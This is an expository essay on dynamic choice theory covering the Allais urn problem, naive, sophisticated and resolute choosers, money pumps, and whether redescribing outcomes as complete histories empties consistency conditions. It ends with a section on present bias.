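# Fine-grained outcomes and whether dynamic consistency still rules anything out

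## What are naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers?

Dynamic choice theory is the part of decision theory that studies sequences of choices, where earlier choices or chance events determine which options remain later. Its central problem is that an agent may make a plan, learn nothing unexpected, and still want to depart from the plan when the time comes to act on it. Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, traces the discussion to the economist Robert Strotz. In 1956 Strotz described a consumer who works out the best schedule of consumption for a coming period and then does not follow it, even though he correctly predicted his future wants and means.

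Theorists sort agents by how they handle this problem. A naive chooser (sometimes called "myopic") starts on whichever plan looks best now, without asking whether it will follow through. A sophisticated chooser predicts its own later choices and picks the best plan that it will follow. A resolute chooser adopts the plan that is best at the start and carries it out because it adopted it, even when it would otherwise prefer to do something else.

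### Trees, plans and preferences

A decision tree is a diagram of an agent's choices and chance events in the order they occur. Squares usually mark choices and circles mark chance events. Every path through the tree ends in an outcome, which is what the agent ends up with, under whatever description the theory uses. For now, outcomes are only sums of money.

A plan specifies what the agent will choose at every choice point it may reach. If a tree contains only choices, a plan leads to one outcome. If the tree also contains chance events, a plan yields a lottery, which is a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities. An agent therefore has to rank lotteries in order to rank plans.

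Expected utility theory is the standard account of how a rational agent does this. It assigns each outcome a number, called its utility, multiplies each utility by the outcome's probability, and adds up the results. The agent prefers the lottery with the larger total. An important consequence here is that if two lotteries offer the same prize with the same probability, that prize adds the same amount to both totals and cancels out. The axiom behind this, independence, requires an agent who prefers lottery A to lottery B also to prefer a mixture of A and any third lottery C to a mixture of B and C in the same proportions.

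Theorists commonly solve a decision tree by backward induction. They start at the last choice points, work out what the agent will choose at each, and replace each point with the result of that choice. They then do the same for the choice points before those, until they reach the beginning of the tree.

### The Allais choices as a two-stage tree

The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known challenge to expected utility theory in 1953. He asked about two pairs of lotteries with very large prizes. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, give the prizes in millions of French francs. Howard Raiffa later recast the problem as a two-stage decision with an urn, and Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, developed it into a pair of decision trees.

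The urn holds 100 balls, 11 white and 89 orange, and the agent draws one at random. If the ball is white, the agent chooses between 100 million for sure and a gamble that pays 500 million with probability 10/11 and nothing otherwise. If the ball is orange, the agent has no choice to make and receives 100 million in the first tree or nothing in the second. The trees are otherwise identical.

Each tree allows two plans. On the safe plan the agent takes the sure 100 million if it draws a white ball; on the risky plan it takes the gamble. Since a white ball has a probability of 11 in 100, the gamble's 10/11 chance of 500 million becomes a 10 per cent chance when the agent looks at it from before the draw. The four plans yield these lotteries:

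| Tree | Plan | Chance of 500 million | Chance of 100 million | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (orange pays 100 million) | Safe | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| First (orange pays 100 million) | Risky | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| Second (orange pays nothing) | Safe | 0% | 11% | 89% |
| Second (orange pays nothing) | Risky | 10% | 0% | 90% |

These are Allais's lotteries. The most common pattern is to prefer the safe plan in the first tree and the risky plan in the second. Allais thought this pattern reasonable, and Baccelli and Mongin stress that he was arguing about what a rational agent may prefer, not only predicting what people do. In the first tree, the safe plan makes a fortune certain, and that certainty can outweigh a chance of something larger. In the second tree, neither plan guarantees a prize. The chances of ending with nothing are almost equal, at 89 and 90 per cent, but the risky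 plan's prize is much larger. Other writers explain the pattern by the regret people would feel if they turned down a certain fortune and ended with nothing.

Expected utility theory forbids the pattern, whatever utilities the agent assigns to money. Write u(100) for the utility of 100 million, and so on. A preference for the safe plan in the first tree means that

u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.89 u(100) + 0.01 u(0).

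Taking 0.89 u(100) from both sides leaves

0.11 u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0).

A preference for the risky plan in the second tree means that

0.10 u(500) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(100) + 0.89 u(0).

Taking 0.89 u(0) from both sides leaves

0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(100),

which contradicts the result for the first tree. Dividing by 0.11 also turns either inequality into a comparison between u(100) and the expected utility of the gamble, and this is the comparison the agent faces once it holds a white ball. An agent who maximises expected utility therefore ranks the plans in both trees just as it will rank the options when the choice arrives, and it never has a reason to change course.

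An Allais agent who looks only at what lies ahead will overturn its plan in one of the two trees. Before the draw, it ranks the safe plan higher in the first tree and the risky plan higher in the second. Once a white ball is drawn, the orange branch is no longer possible, and both trees offer the same choice between 100 million for sure and the gamble. The agent must therefore choose the same way in both. Taking the gamble overturns its plan in the first tree, and taking the sure money overturns its plan in the second.

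From here on, we will assume that the agent takes the sure 100 million when the choice arrives. The first tree then poses no problem, so we only need to consider the second.

### Three ways through the second tree

Before the draw, the naive chooser ranks the risky plan first and adopts it, expecting a 10 per cent chance of 500 million. If it draws a white ball, it reconsiders and takes the 100 million. So from the start it really had an 11 per cent chance of 100 million, the lottery it ranked lower. If someone had offered before the draw to lock in the gamble for a small fee, the naive chooser would have declined, because it expected to take the gamble anyway.

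The sophisticated chooser applies backward induction. It starts with the choice after a white ball and predicts that it will take the sure money. It therefore rules out the risky plan, which it would not follow, and is left with the safe plan. In the bare tree, it acts exactly as the naive chooser does and differs only in what it expects to do.

They behave differently once the agent can act before the draw. Suppose the agent can pay one million francs to sign a contract that commits it to the gamble if the ball is white. Without the contract, the sophisticated chooser foresees an 11 per cent chance of 100 million. With it, the chooser has a 10 per cent chance of 499 million, after the fee, and a 90 per cent chance of losing one million. It prefers a 10 per cent chance of 500 million to an 11 per cent chance of 100 million, and if that preference is strong enough to outweigh the fee, it signs.

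In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, Ulysses reasons the same way. He would most like to hear the Sirens unrestrained and then sail home, but he predicts that he would stay on their island, so he accepts the humiliation of being tied to the mast. The encyclopedia's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a more ordinary case, in which an employee joins a pension scheme with a penalty for withdrawals because she knows that she will otherwise spend the money.

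The resolute chooser adopts the risky plan and, if the ball is white, takes the gamble without needing a contract to bind it. It gets the lottery it ranked highest at the start and, however the draw and the gamble turn out, ends up a million francs richer than the sophisticated chooser who paid to bind itself. But it has to turn down a sure 100 million francs, which it would take if it faced the same two options without a prior plan. The philosopher Edward McClennen gave this way of choosing its main defence in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), which builds a theory of rational choice around the conflict between conditions on dynamic choice that each look plausible. Many decision theorists remain unpersuaded and think rationality requires sophisticated choice.

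The distinctions began with cases of changing taste. In an example from the economist Peter Hammond, retold by Lotito, a person would most like to take an addictive drug while it is harmless and then stop, would next prefer never to start, and likes addiction least. Once he has started, however, he will prefer to go on. A naive chooser starts and becomes an addict, a sophisticated chooser abstains, and a resolute chooser starts and then stops as planned. In the urn case, the Allais agent's ranking of lotteries need not change between the two choices, as the addict's tastes do. Its reversal comes from applying one fixed ranking first to the whole tree and then to the part that is left, so it need not involve weakness of will.

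### Dynamic consistency and separability

In Raiffa's version of the urn, the agent announces at 8.55 what it will choose if it draws a white ball. It draws a white ball at 9.00 and chooses at 9.05. Raiffa argued that this choice should not depend on what an orange ball would have paid, and that it should match the announcement.

Saying no about the orange ball amounts to accepting separability, the condition that a choice inside a tree should be the one the agent would make if the remaining part were the whole tree. Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, states it as the condition that the agent ignores history when it decides. Hill and Machina both call it "consequentialism", a word with a different meaning in ethics.

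Answering no to the question about the timetable amounts to accepting dynamic consistency, which requires that the plan an agent ranks best at the start is still the one it ranks best at each later choice point the plan leads to. This condition on rankings is stricter than a notion Lotito points out in some of Hammond's work, which counts choices as consistent as long as each is a step in some plan. The looser notion rules out nothing, because any path through a decision tree is a series of steps in some plan.

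Lotito counts the sophisticated chooser as dynamically consistent because it never adopts a plan that it later drops. By the definition used here, its preferences are still inconsistent, since it ranks the risky plan first at 8.55 and the sure money first at 9.05. It foresees the switch and plans around it, so it has a use for the contract.

Put together, the two conditions leave no room for the Allais preferences. Separability requires the same choice after a white ball in both trees, and dynamic consistency then requires the agent to have ranked the plans accordingly before the draw, again in both trees. Hammond turned reasoning of this kind into a theorem in support of expected utility. The reasoning also needs a less conspicuous premise, plan reduction, on which an agent ranks plans by the overall lotteries they yield, as the table above does. McClennen questioned plan reduction as well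 as separability, according to *Do Dynamic-Choice "Exploitation" Arguments Justify the Standard Rationality Axioms of Decision Theory?*

Someone who wants to keep the Allais preferences can resolve the conflict by giving up either dynamic consistency or separability. An agent that gives up dynamic consistency looks only ahead, takes the sure money after a white ball in both trees and accepts the reversal in the second. Naive and sophisticated choosers both do this. An agent that gives up separability, as Machina proposed, still takes account of the parts of the tree that chance has ruled out. On his view, the agent has borne the risk of an orange ball, and that risk remains relevant even though the ball turned out white. After a white ball in the second tree, his agent still compares a 10 per cent chance of 500 million with an 11 per cent chance of 100 million, so it takes the gamble. In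 the first tree it still compares a certain 100 million with a lottery that might have left it with nothing, so it takes the sure money. It carries out both plans, but it chooses differently at two points where the same sums of money lie ahead. A resolute chooser makes the same choices by sticking to its plan.

Hill suggests another way out of a related problem, in which the agent does not know all the probabilities. He argues that the apparent clash arises because theorists assume the agent plans with the same decision tree they do, while the agent may have other contingencies in mind. His argument does not apply to the urn example, where by stipulation the agent knows exactly what it may learn and when.

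### Money pumps

One traditional argument against being inconsistent is that it costs the agent money. A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it paying for what it could have kept for free. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on dynamic choice, Alex prefers computer A to computer B, B to C, and C to A, each strongly enough to pay a dollar for the exchange. He starts with computer C and 100 dollars. He pays a dollar to swap C for B, another to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C. He now has the computer he started with and 97 dollars, and he will keep paying if the offers continue. More elaborate money pumps can exploit even an agent who knows which trades are coming.

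Unlike Alex's preferences, the Allais agent's are not cyclic, but a sophisticated Allais agent also pays for something that was free. The second tree already offered the gamble, and the agent gave up a million francs only to make sure of taking it. Much of the case for separable preferences over lotteries rests on arguments of this type. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) argues that the most compelling argument from an agent's own ends is that agents without such preferences end up badly off by their own lights in some dynamic choices, and then that even this argument fails.

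Every step so far has described outcomes as sums of money, so ending up with nothing is the same outcome whether or not the agent turned down a certain fortune first. There is an old objection to this assumption. If an outcome may include the options an agent passed up, the plans it made and the regret it feels, then any apparent reversal can count as a choice between different outcomes, and every sequence of choices is dynamically consistent. Nobody could then tell naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers apart by what they do, because each one's choices would fit some consistent ranking of outcomes if the outcomes were described finely enough.

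## Why would an outcome include what was passed up?

People often care about how they came by something as well as what it is. Someone may enjoy a large slice of cake but not want to be the person who took the largest one. If that is reasonable, describing her options only by the slice she would get leaves out part of what she is choosing between. The best-known examples each involve a single choice, with no plans or later stages.

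### Cake, tea and fasting

The economist Amartya Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, described a person who picks first from a plate of cake and leaves the rest for someone else. She takes the medium piece when the plate holds a small, a medium and a large piece, but takes the small piece when the large one is not there.

Her choices break a condition that decision theorists call property α, or the Chernoff condition. If an agent chooses an option from a larger set, it should also choose that option from any smaller set that contains it. Write C(S) for whatever the agent chooses from the set S. The condition is then:

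if S is part of T, and x is in both S and C(T), then x is in C(S).

Baccelli (2013), in *Le comportement et le concept de choix*, gives the example of someone who picks an apple from an apple, a pear and an orange. She should also pick the apple when there is only an apple and a pear. Baccelli notes that this requirement is the weakest of the classical conditions on choice. It is hard to reject, because an agent that always takes whatever it ranks highest must satisfy it. If the medium piece of cake ranks above the small and the large one, it still ranks above the small one when the large one is removed. No ranking of the three pieces therefore produces both of her choices of cake.

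Yet her choices aren't strange, because she is being polite and her rule is to take the second-largest piece. Taking the medium piece is modest if a larger one is available, but greedy if it is the largest left.

In another of Sen's examples, someone would rather accept a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea than stay at home. But if the acquaintance offers her a choice of tea or cocaine, she stays at home. She never wanted the cocaine, but she learns something about her host from the offer. Luce and Raiffa used a similar case in 1957. In Baccelli's retelling, a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant orders steamed fish rather than steak tartare, then switches to the steak when he learns that the kitchen also serves frogs' legs, which he takes as a sign of a good restaurant.

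Baccelli points out that the tea example works only if the plain invitation comes first. If the acquaintance had mentioned cocaine first and later offered only tea, she would presumably have stayed at home both times, and her choices would have satisfied the condition. Her apparent inconsistency results from learning something between the two choices. The cake example doesn't have this problem, because she can see every piece on the plate and her rule leads to the same choices in either order.

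Sen also described a person who fasts when there is plenty to eat but eats when there is only a little food, because refusing so little would not be much of a fast. Baccelli argues that we should describe this person as caring about which set of options he faces. He would rather choose when there is plenty of food than when there is little, and that preference is consistent.

### Putting the act of choice into the outcome

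Sen concluded that the idea of internal consistency of choice is "essentially confused". On his view, we cannot tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the agent's objectives, values or norms. We cannot tell from the two plates of cake alone whether the person is muddled or polite, because that depends on what she was trying to do.

Other theorists have used the same examples to defend the consistency conditions, arguing that the problem is how we describe the options. Sen's later article *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997) supplies useful terms for this argument. A culmination outcome is the end result by itself, such as having the medium piece of cake. A comprehensive outcome also includes how the result came about, such as the act of choosing and the options the agent turned down. Whether a guest grabs the largest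 piece or the host hands it to her, the culmination outcome is the same, but the comprehensive outcomes differ, and most people would care about the difference.

With comprehensive outcomes, the polite guest no longer violates Property α. As Baccelli and Mongin explain, from the smaller plate she can have the small piece and leave the medium one, or have the medium piece and leave the small one. From the larger plate, she can have the medium piece and leave the small and large ones, and so on. No option on one plate appears on the other. Property α only applies when one set of options contains the other, so it doesn't constrain her two choices. The same is true of the invitation once we distinguish "tea when tea is the only offer" from "tea when cocaine is also on offer".

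This rescue avoids a violation only by making the condition inapplicable, so she would have satisfied it whatever she had taken from the two plates. Baccelli and Mongin find the same result in a more formal treatment by Bossert and Suzumura, which leaves the pieces of cake as they are and adds a norm that forbids certain options in each set. Bossert and Suzumura adapt property α so that it compares only the permitted options. But politeness forbids the medium piece when it is the largest on the plate, so the adapted condition doesn't apply to her case either.

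A better description labels the pieces by rank, so that one plate holds the largest and second-largest pieces, and the other holds those two and the smallest. Both labels on the smaller plate also appear on the larger one, so the condition seems to apply, although Baccelli and Mongin say that it holds vacuously here too. The guest satisfies it by taking the second-largest piece each time. Someone who took the second-largest of three pieces and then the largest of two would violate it. So a redescription can make sense of one choice and still allow others to be errors, provided that it treats some options from different sets as the same.

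### Maurice

The standard example in this debate appears in the philosopher John Broome's book *Weighing Goods* (1991) and again in his paper *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993). It concerns transitivity, the requirement that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Maurice is choosing how to spend a holiday, and his preferences go in a circle.

| Maurice's options | What he prefers | Why |
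|---|---|---|
| Home or Rome | Home | Visiting cities bores him |
| Rome or mountaineering | Rome | Mountaineering frightens him |
| Home or mountaineering | Mountaineering | Staying at home would be cowardly |

Maurice doesn't think it cowardly to choose Rome over the mountains, because he regards a trip to Rome as cultured. Filipović (2024) remarks in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* that this explanation makes a kind of sense, which is awkward for anyone who thinks that reason requires transitivity. The same pattern can arise whenever an agent cares about two or more features of its options and those features conflict in some pairs of options but not in others.

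The usual reply is that "home" covers two different outcomes. If the alternative is Rome, Maurice can stay at home without being a coward. If the alternative is mountaineering, he stays at home as a coward. His preferences then form a single ranking:

home without cowardice > Rome > mountaineering > home with cowardice.

Each of his three preferences compares neighbours in this ranking, and the circle is gone. Philosophers call this move reindividuation or, more plainly, redescription.

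Transitivity now implies that Maurice prefers staying home without cowardice to going mountaineering. He can never act on that preference, because staying home is cowardly whenever he has been offered mountaineering. Splitting the outcome therefore makes his ranking consistent partly by adding comparisons that none of his choices could reveal.

### Herb, and a recipe for any cycle

Filipović compares Maurice with Herb, an investor who is choosing between shares in Fiat, Renault and Volkswagen and wants only a higher return. Herb hates the idea of buying Fiat when he could have Volkswagen, or Volkswagen when he could have Renault, but he thinks Fiat is a good buy when the alternative is Renault. So he prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat. This cycle looks plainly irrational, because he seems to judge each share by the alternative it is paired with.

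Yet the move that helped Maurice works just as well for Herb. We split "Fiat" into "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen", and his ranking becomes:

Fiat (against Renault) > Renault > Volkswagen > Fiat (against Volkswagen).

Nothing here depends on cars or shares. Take any agent who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Replace A with two outcomes, "A when B was the alternative" and "A when C was the alternative". The ranking is now

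A (against B) > B > C > A (against C),

which is transitive. It works for Alex, the computer buyer from the money pump, without our knowing anything about why he likes one computer more than another.

We can go further and remove every possible inconsistency between choices from different sets. Label each option with the whole set from which the agent could choose it, so that an apple from a bowl of two fruits and an apple from a bowl of three are different outcomes. Each labelled outcome then appears in only one set. Now give a utility of 1 to whatever the agent chooses from each set and a utility of 0 to everything else:

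u(x, S) = 1 if x is in C(S), and 0 otherwise.

The agent maximises this utility in every choice it makes. The formula works for the polite guest, and would work as well for someone who chose by rolling dice. If the agent chooses differently from the same set on Monday and Tuesday, we only have to add the day to the label. We therefore learn nothing about the agent from the fact that property α and transitivity both hold.

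For many decision theorists this is a serious problem, because consistency is all they ask of a rational agent. On a view that goes back to David Hume, no preference is irrational by itself, however self-destructive or odd; only certain combinations of preferences are. If redescription can make every combination acceptable, then, as Filipović says, this view of rationality becomes vacuous. Broome concluded that Humeans must either accept every pattern of choice or admit that some preferences are unreasonable in themselves.

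### Early warnings

Decision theorists had seen the danger well before the Maurice example appeared. Baccelli and Mongin collect three warnings from the years when counterexamples to expected utility theory were accumulating. In 1968 Raiffa described, without endorsing, the reply that the Allais choices break no axiom if getting nothing after turning down a certain fortune counts as a separate outcome from simply getting nothing. He complained that with this flexibility "no longer is zero the same as zero".

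The psychologist Amos Tversky put the objection more generally in 1975, after considering a similar appeal to regret. He wrote that without constraints on how we interpret outcomes, we can always interpret them so that the axioms hold, which leaves the theory empty both as a description and as a norm. It would neither predict what an agent does nor advise the agent what to do, because any behaviour would satisfy it.

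MacCrimmon and Larsson made a more moderate point in 1979 about one of the postulates in Leonard Savage's version of expected utility theory. The postulate says, roughly, that the event an agent would rather bet on should not depend on the size of the prize. They observed that if we redefined the outcomes after every apparent violation, the postulate would become a tautology. But they thought theorists had to strike a balance between redefining outcomes and accepting that the postulate had been violated.

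That seems the right response to Sen's examples as well. It would be wrong to call the polite guest irrational just because the outcomes were described only by the size of each slice of cake. But if a theorist adds another detail to the outcomes whenever a choice looks irrational, no one will ever count as irrational.

### What Maurice has that Herb lacks

Maurice's and Herb's cases are formally the same. Each man has a cycle of three preferences, which we remove by splitting one option according to what he turned down. Most people will still feel that Maurice has some justification for his preferences and that Herb has none.

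Filipović uses a variation on Maurice's example, following a point made by José Luis Bermúdez, to show that we can't separate his case from Herb's just by saying that Maurice's distinction concerns his conduct and Herb's only his feelings. Suppose Maurice doesn't worry about cowardice. He expects that if he turned down mountaineering and stayed at home, he would watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly. If he turned down Rome, he wouldn't watch a documentary about Rome, so he wouldn't feel silly. He has the same cycle and the same way out of it, but the difference between the two kinds of staying at home is now a feeling. Filipović asks why feeling silly should count if Herb's hatred of certain purchases does not. Anyone who proposes a rule for limiting redescription will have to answer that question.

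The intuitive difference has more to do with what each man wants from his choice. Maurice wants a pleasant holiday and doesn't want to be a coward. If he turns down the mountains to stay at home, he loses something he cares about, and he can say what it is. Even the Maurice who feels silly can point to a worse week at home. Herb wants only a higher return, and a Fiat share will earn him the same return whether he turned down Renault or Volkswagen to buy it.

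## How can a finer description make any sequence of choices consistent?

Labelling each option with the set it came from was enough to make single choices consistent. A sequence needs a more detailed label, because what an agent does at 9.05 may depend on what it did at 8.55. The usual proposal treats each outcome as a complete history, everything that happens along one path through the decision tree, including the options the agent passed up and the plans it made. Two different paths then never end in the same outcome, even if they pay the same amount of money.

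### Counting steps

An agent's rule specifies what it would do at every choice point in a tree, including points it would never reach by its own choices. The rule can be as strange as we like, so an agent following it might trade computers in a circle, as Alex did. We want a utility function over complete histories that makes following this rule the best thing the agent can do.

The simplest one gives a history one point for each step at which the agent does what the rule says:

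U(h) = the number of steps in h at which the agent follows its rule.

But if some paths contain more choices than others, the agent could break its rule once to get onto a longer path and collect more points there. So we add dummy steps, each with only one option, to the shorter paths until every path has T steps. The agent automatically follows its rule at a dummy step, so it gets a point there. U(h) is then T minus the number of times the agent broke its rule.

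We can now prove by backward induction that the rule is optimal at every choice point, starting with the last step on any path. Whatever happened earlier, the agent reaches that step with some number of points, c. It finishes with c + 1 if it follows the rule and with c if it doesn't, so following the rule is better.

Now take an earlier choice point with r steps after it, and suppose we have already shown that the agent will follow the rule at all of those steps. It will collect r points from them whatever it does now, so following the rule now gives it c + 1 + r in total, and breaking the rule gives it c + r. Following the rule is better again, and we can repeat the argument until we reach the start of the tree. Chance events make no difference, because the agent collects the same r points on every branch.

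The rule is also the best plan at the start, since it yields T points for certain and no history is worth more. The agent therefore ranks the same plan first at the start and at every later point, as dynamic consistency requires. It also maximises expected utility, whatever the probabilities of the chance events. If the tree never ends, the total number of points may be infinite, but we can keep it finite by making each point worth half as much as the one before.

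A cruder utility function assigns 1 to every history in which the agent always follows the rule and 0 to all others. This also makes following the rule the best plan at the start. But once the agent has broken the rule, every continuation gets 0, so following the rule is no better than any other option. Counting steps avoids these ties. An agent that has broken the rule once still does better by following it from then on, so the count can also explain its choices after a mistake.

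Researchers who train AI systems with rewards have used similar constructions for a different purpose. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018) sets out to show that some reward function would make an agent behave as its user intends. It gives an example that rewards the agent every few steps if and only if its history belongs to a chosen set of acceptable histories. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives a small example in which an agent collecting diamonds gets a reward only if it takes one step up, then steps to the right, and then stops. The paper concedes that a reward for a single way of behaving has little practical use, because programming the behaviour directly would usually be easier. Our utility function has the same weakness. We have to know the rule before we can count the points, so no agent could use them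 to work out what to do.

The construction also works less well for an agent that chooses at random. Suppose it goes left 70 per cent of the time and right 30 per cent of the time. The expected utility of this mixture is a weighted average of the utilities of left and right, so it can't be higher than the better of the two. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) makes the general point that there is always an optimal policy without randomness. We could give both directions the same utility, but then always going left would be just as good as the mixture. The problem disappears if the agent tosses a coin and the toss is part of the history, because "left if heads, right if tails" is an ordinary rule.

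### The second Allais tree again

In the second Allais tree, an orange ball pays nothing and a white ball leads to a choice between 100 million francs for sure and the gamble on 500 million. We now include what the agent does at 8.55. It can announce that it will take the gamble, announce that it will take the sure money, or pay a million francs for the contract that commits it to the gamble. At 9.05 it has a real choice only if the ball is white and it hasn't signed the contract. Otherwise we use a dummy second step, so that every history has two steps.

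Consider three agents, each with its own rule:

- The switcher announces the gamble. If it draws a white ball and is free to choose, it takes the sure money.
- The binder signs the contract. If it ever found itself free to choose after a white ball, it would take the sure money.
- The keeper announces the gamble and, after a white ball, does whatever it announced.

They act as the naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers did. Counting the steps at which a history follows each rule gives three utility functions:

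| History | Switcher's utility | Binder's utility | Keeper's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announce gamble, white ball, take sure money | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Announce gamble, white ball, gamble | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Announce gamble, orange ball | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Announce sure money, white ball, take sure money | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Announce sure money, white ball, gamble | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Announce sure money, orange ball | 1 | 1 | 1 |
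| Sign contract, either ball | 1 | 2 | 1 |

A naive chooser with the switcher's utilities likes best the plan to announce the gamble and then take the sure money, which is worth 2 points whichever ball it draws. If the ball is white, it compares its options again, finds that the sure money is worth 2 points and the gamble 1, and takes the sure money as planned.

A sophisticated chooser with the same utilities starts from 9.05 and predicts that it would take the sure money after either announcement. Announcing the gamble is therefore worth 2 points, while announcing the sure money or signing the contract is worth 1. So it announces the gamble and later takes the money, as the naive chooser did. A resolute chooser adopts the same plan and carries it out without having to resist any temptation to change course.

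With the binder's utilities, signing is worth 2 points for certain and nothing else is worth more than 1, so all three choosers sign. With the keeper's utilities, all three announce the gamble and go through with it. Even the sophisticated chooser doesn't need the contract, because it predicts that it will gamble without it.

When outcomes are described this finely, naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers make the same decisions under any rule. With more ordinary outcomes, theorists have to show when the three agree. Kubler, for example, gives conditions on preferences under which they make the same decisions about consumption and investment.

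But the new utilities change the explanation of why each agent acts. The announcement used to express the agent's plan, and now it is only the first step in a history. The naive chooser in the original story sincerely expected to gamble and turned out to be wrong, whereas the switcher's utilities imply that it planned from the start to announce one thing and do another. The sophisticated chooser paid for the contract because it foresaw a change of mind. The binder has no change of mind to guard against, because its utilities make signing the best option in itself.

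### One path or every tree

The claim that redescription can make any sequence of choices consistent is almost trivially true on a weak reading. If we watch an agent go through a tree once, its behaviour fits a utility function that ranks that history above every other, as AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out. We often don't need fine outcomes for this. For example, Alex finished with the computer he started with and three dollars less. If he most wanted that computer and exactly 97 dollars, each of his trades was sensible. That would be an odd thing to want, but a single run of trades can't show that he didn't want it.

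A more ambitious claim covers what the agent would do at every choice point in every tree. With ordinary outcomes, this much information can reveal an inconsistency. In *Rational choice*, Ahmed proposes a test for it. If an agent's choices can take it through a sequence of decisions to some outcome, that outcome should be among those it would have chosen directly from everything the sequence could lead to. Ahmed calls the resulting constraints weak but not vacuous.

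Alex fails this test. Suppose he would take computer A if a shop offered him all three at once. He won't end up with A if he instead chooses between A and B first, and then between the one he picked and C. If he ignores the second choice, he picks A and then swaps it for C. If he looks ahead, he sees that picking A would leave him with C, so he picks B, which he prefers to C, and keeps it.

Complete histories make his choices consistent, because the shop never offered him "computer B, after choosing it over A and then refusing C". To make every agent's choices consistent, however, we have to include more than what happened on the agent's path. Machina's Allais agent takes the sure money after a white ball in the first tree and the gamble after a white ball in the second. If it makes no announcement, the same events lead up to both choices, and it faces the same two options each time. The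 only difference is what an orange ball would have paid. We have to include that in the outcome, although the orange ball never came up and the agent never had a chance to refuse what it would have paid.

*Consequentialism in dynamic games* (Perea, 2025) gives the example of an argument with your friend Barbara. You can stay, leave quietly or slam the door on your way out. If you stay, she may start shouting. You would rather slam the door if you think she would have shouted, and leave quietly if you think she wouldn't have. If outcomes include only what people actually do, slamming the door leads to the same outcome whether or not she would have shouted, so no ranking of outcomes can explain your preference. Perea therefore includes in the outcome what Barbara would have done if you had stayed. At the extreme, an outcome could include everything each of you would have done at every point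 in the argument.

Even this doesn't restore separability because, as Perea observes, your preference still depends on the possibility that Barbara shouts, which belongs to a part of the tree you have already left.

Once each outcome includes the whole tree, no outcome can appear in two trees. The argument against the Allais preferences then fails, because it used the same u(100) and u(0) in both trees. If the utilities in the first tree are separate from those in the second, the agent can consistently have both preferences. Even within one tree, the lotteries that follow from two different actions have no outcomes in common if outcomes are histories, as Hibbard (2014) notes in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*. The independence axiom lets us cancel whatever two lotteries share, so in this case there is nothing to cancel.

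### What the agent says it prefers

So far we have only tried to fit what agents do. If we also ask the agent at each stage how it ranks the histories that are still possible, and we believe its answers, then describing outcomes as complete histories can no longer make every agent consistent. For example, the naive chooser in the second Allais tree remains inconsistent.

Suppose it has announced the gamble. Let g be its expected utility if it draws a white ball and gambles, s its utility if it draws a white ball and takes the sure money, and o its utility if it draws an orange ball. All three cover complete histories, so they may include regret, broken announcements and anything else the agent cares about. Before the draw, the value of planning to gamble minus the value of planning to take the money is

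(0.11 g + 0.89 o) − (0.11 s + 0.89 o) = 0.11 (g − s).

After a white ball, the difference is g − s. If one difference is positive, so is the other. But the naive chooser ranks gambling higher at 8.55 and taking the money higher at 9.05. No utilities for complete histories can produce both rankings. Redescription can make someone consistent if they have the Allais preferences and follow through on them, as Machina's agent does, but not if they sincerely report a change of mind about the same histories.

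Perea has another example of rankings that complete histories can't accommodate. Three players don't see all of one another's moves, and one of them ranks its strategies under every possible belief about what the other two will do. The rankings suggest that this player is indifferent between histories W and X, and between X and Y, but prefers W to Z and Z to Y. The indifferences would require W and Y to have the same utility, but the preferences would require W to have more. We could fit these rankings only by making the outcomes finer than the histories, for instance by including what the other players would have done elsewhere in the game.

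### Present bias

An agent with present-biased preferences gives extra weight to whatever it can have immediately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists such preferences among the sources of dynamic choice problems. They are a simple test case for redescription because they involve no chance events.

Suppose an agent gives full weight to a reward it can have now and a weight of 0.5 to any later reward, however distant. At date 1 it will choose between a reward of 10 at once and a reward of 15 at date 2. It values the two options as follows:

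| When it judges | Take 10 at date 1 | Wait for 15 at date 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Date 0 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0.5 × 15 = 7.5 |
| Date 1 | 10 | 0.5 × 15 = 7.5 |

At date 0 the agent wants to wait for the 15, but at date 1 it takes the 10.

Its behaviour is easy to rationalise, because we can give it a point for taking the 10. We can do this even if it pays at date 0 for a contract that forces it to wait. The payment looks like evidence that the agent expects to change its mind, but it also fits this ranking of histories:

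15 with a contract > 10 without a contract > 15 without a contract.

An agent with this ranking never changes its mind. It signs the contract if someone offers it and takes the 10 if nobody does, because it dislikes waiting when it is free not to.

At date 0, however, the real agent also prefers waiting to taking the 10 when there is no contract. It can't act on that preference at date 0, because any way of settling the later choice in advance would amount to a contract. We know about the preference only from what the agent tells us or from other evidence of what it thinks. If we accept that evidence, the agent ranks the same two complete histories in opposite orders at dates 0 and 1. Adding detail about forgone rewards, failed plans or regret doesn't remove this reversal, because a history includes the same details whenever the agent thinks about it.

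To remove the conflict, we have to include the date of the evaluation in the outcome too. The four entries in the table then belong to four different outcomes, which fit into one consistent ranking. "10, judged at date 1" comes first, the two versions of waiting tie for second, and "10, judged at date 0" comes last. We can do the same for any change of preference by letting U(h, t) be the utility the agent gives to history h at date t. Hammond's addict, who first wants to stop taking the drug and later wants to continue, becomes consistent in the same way.

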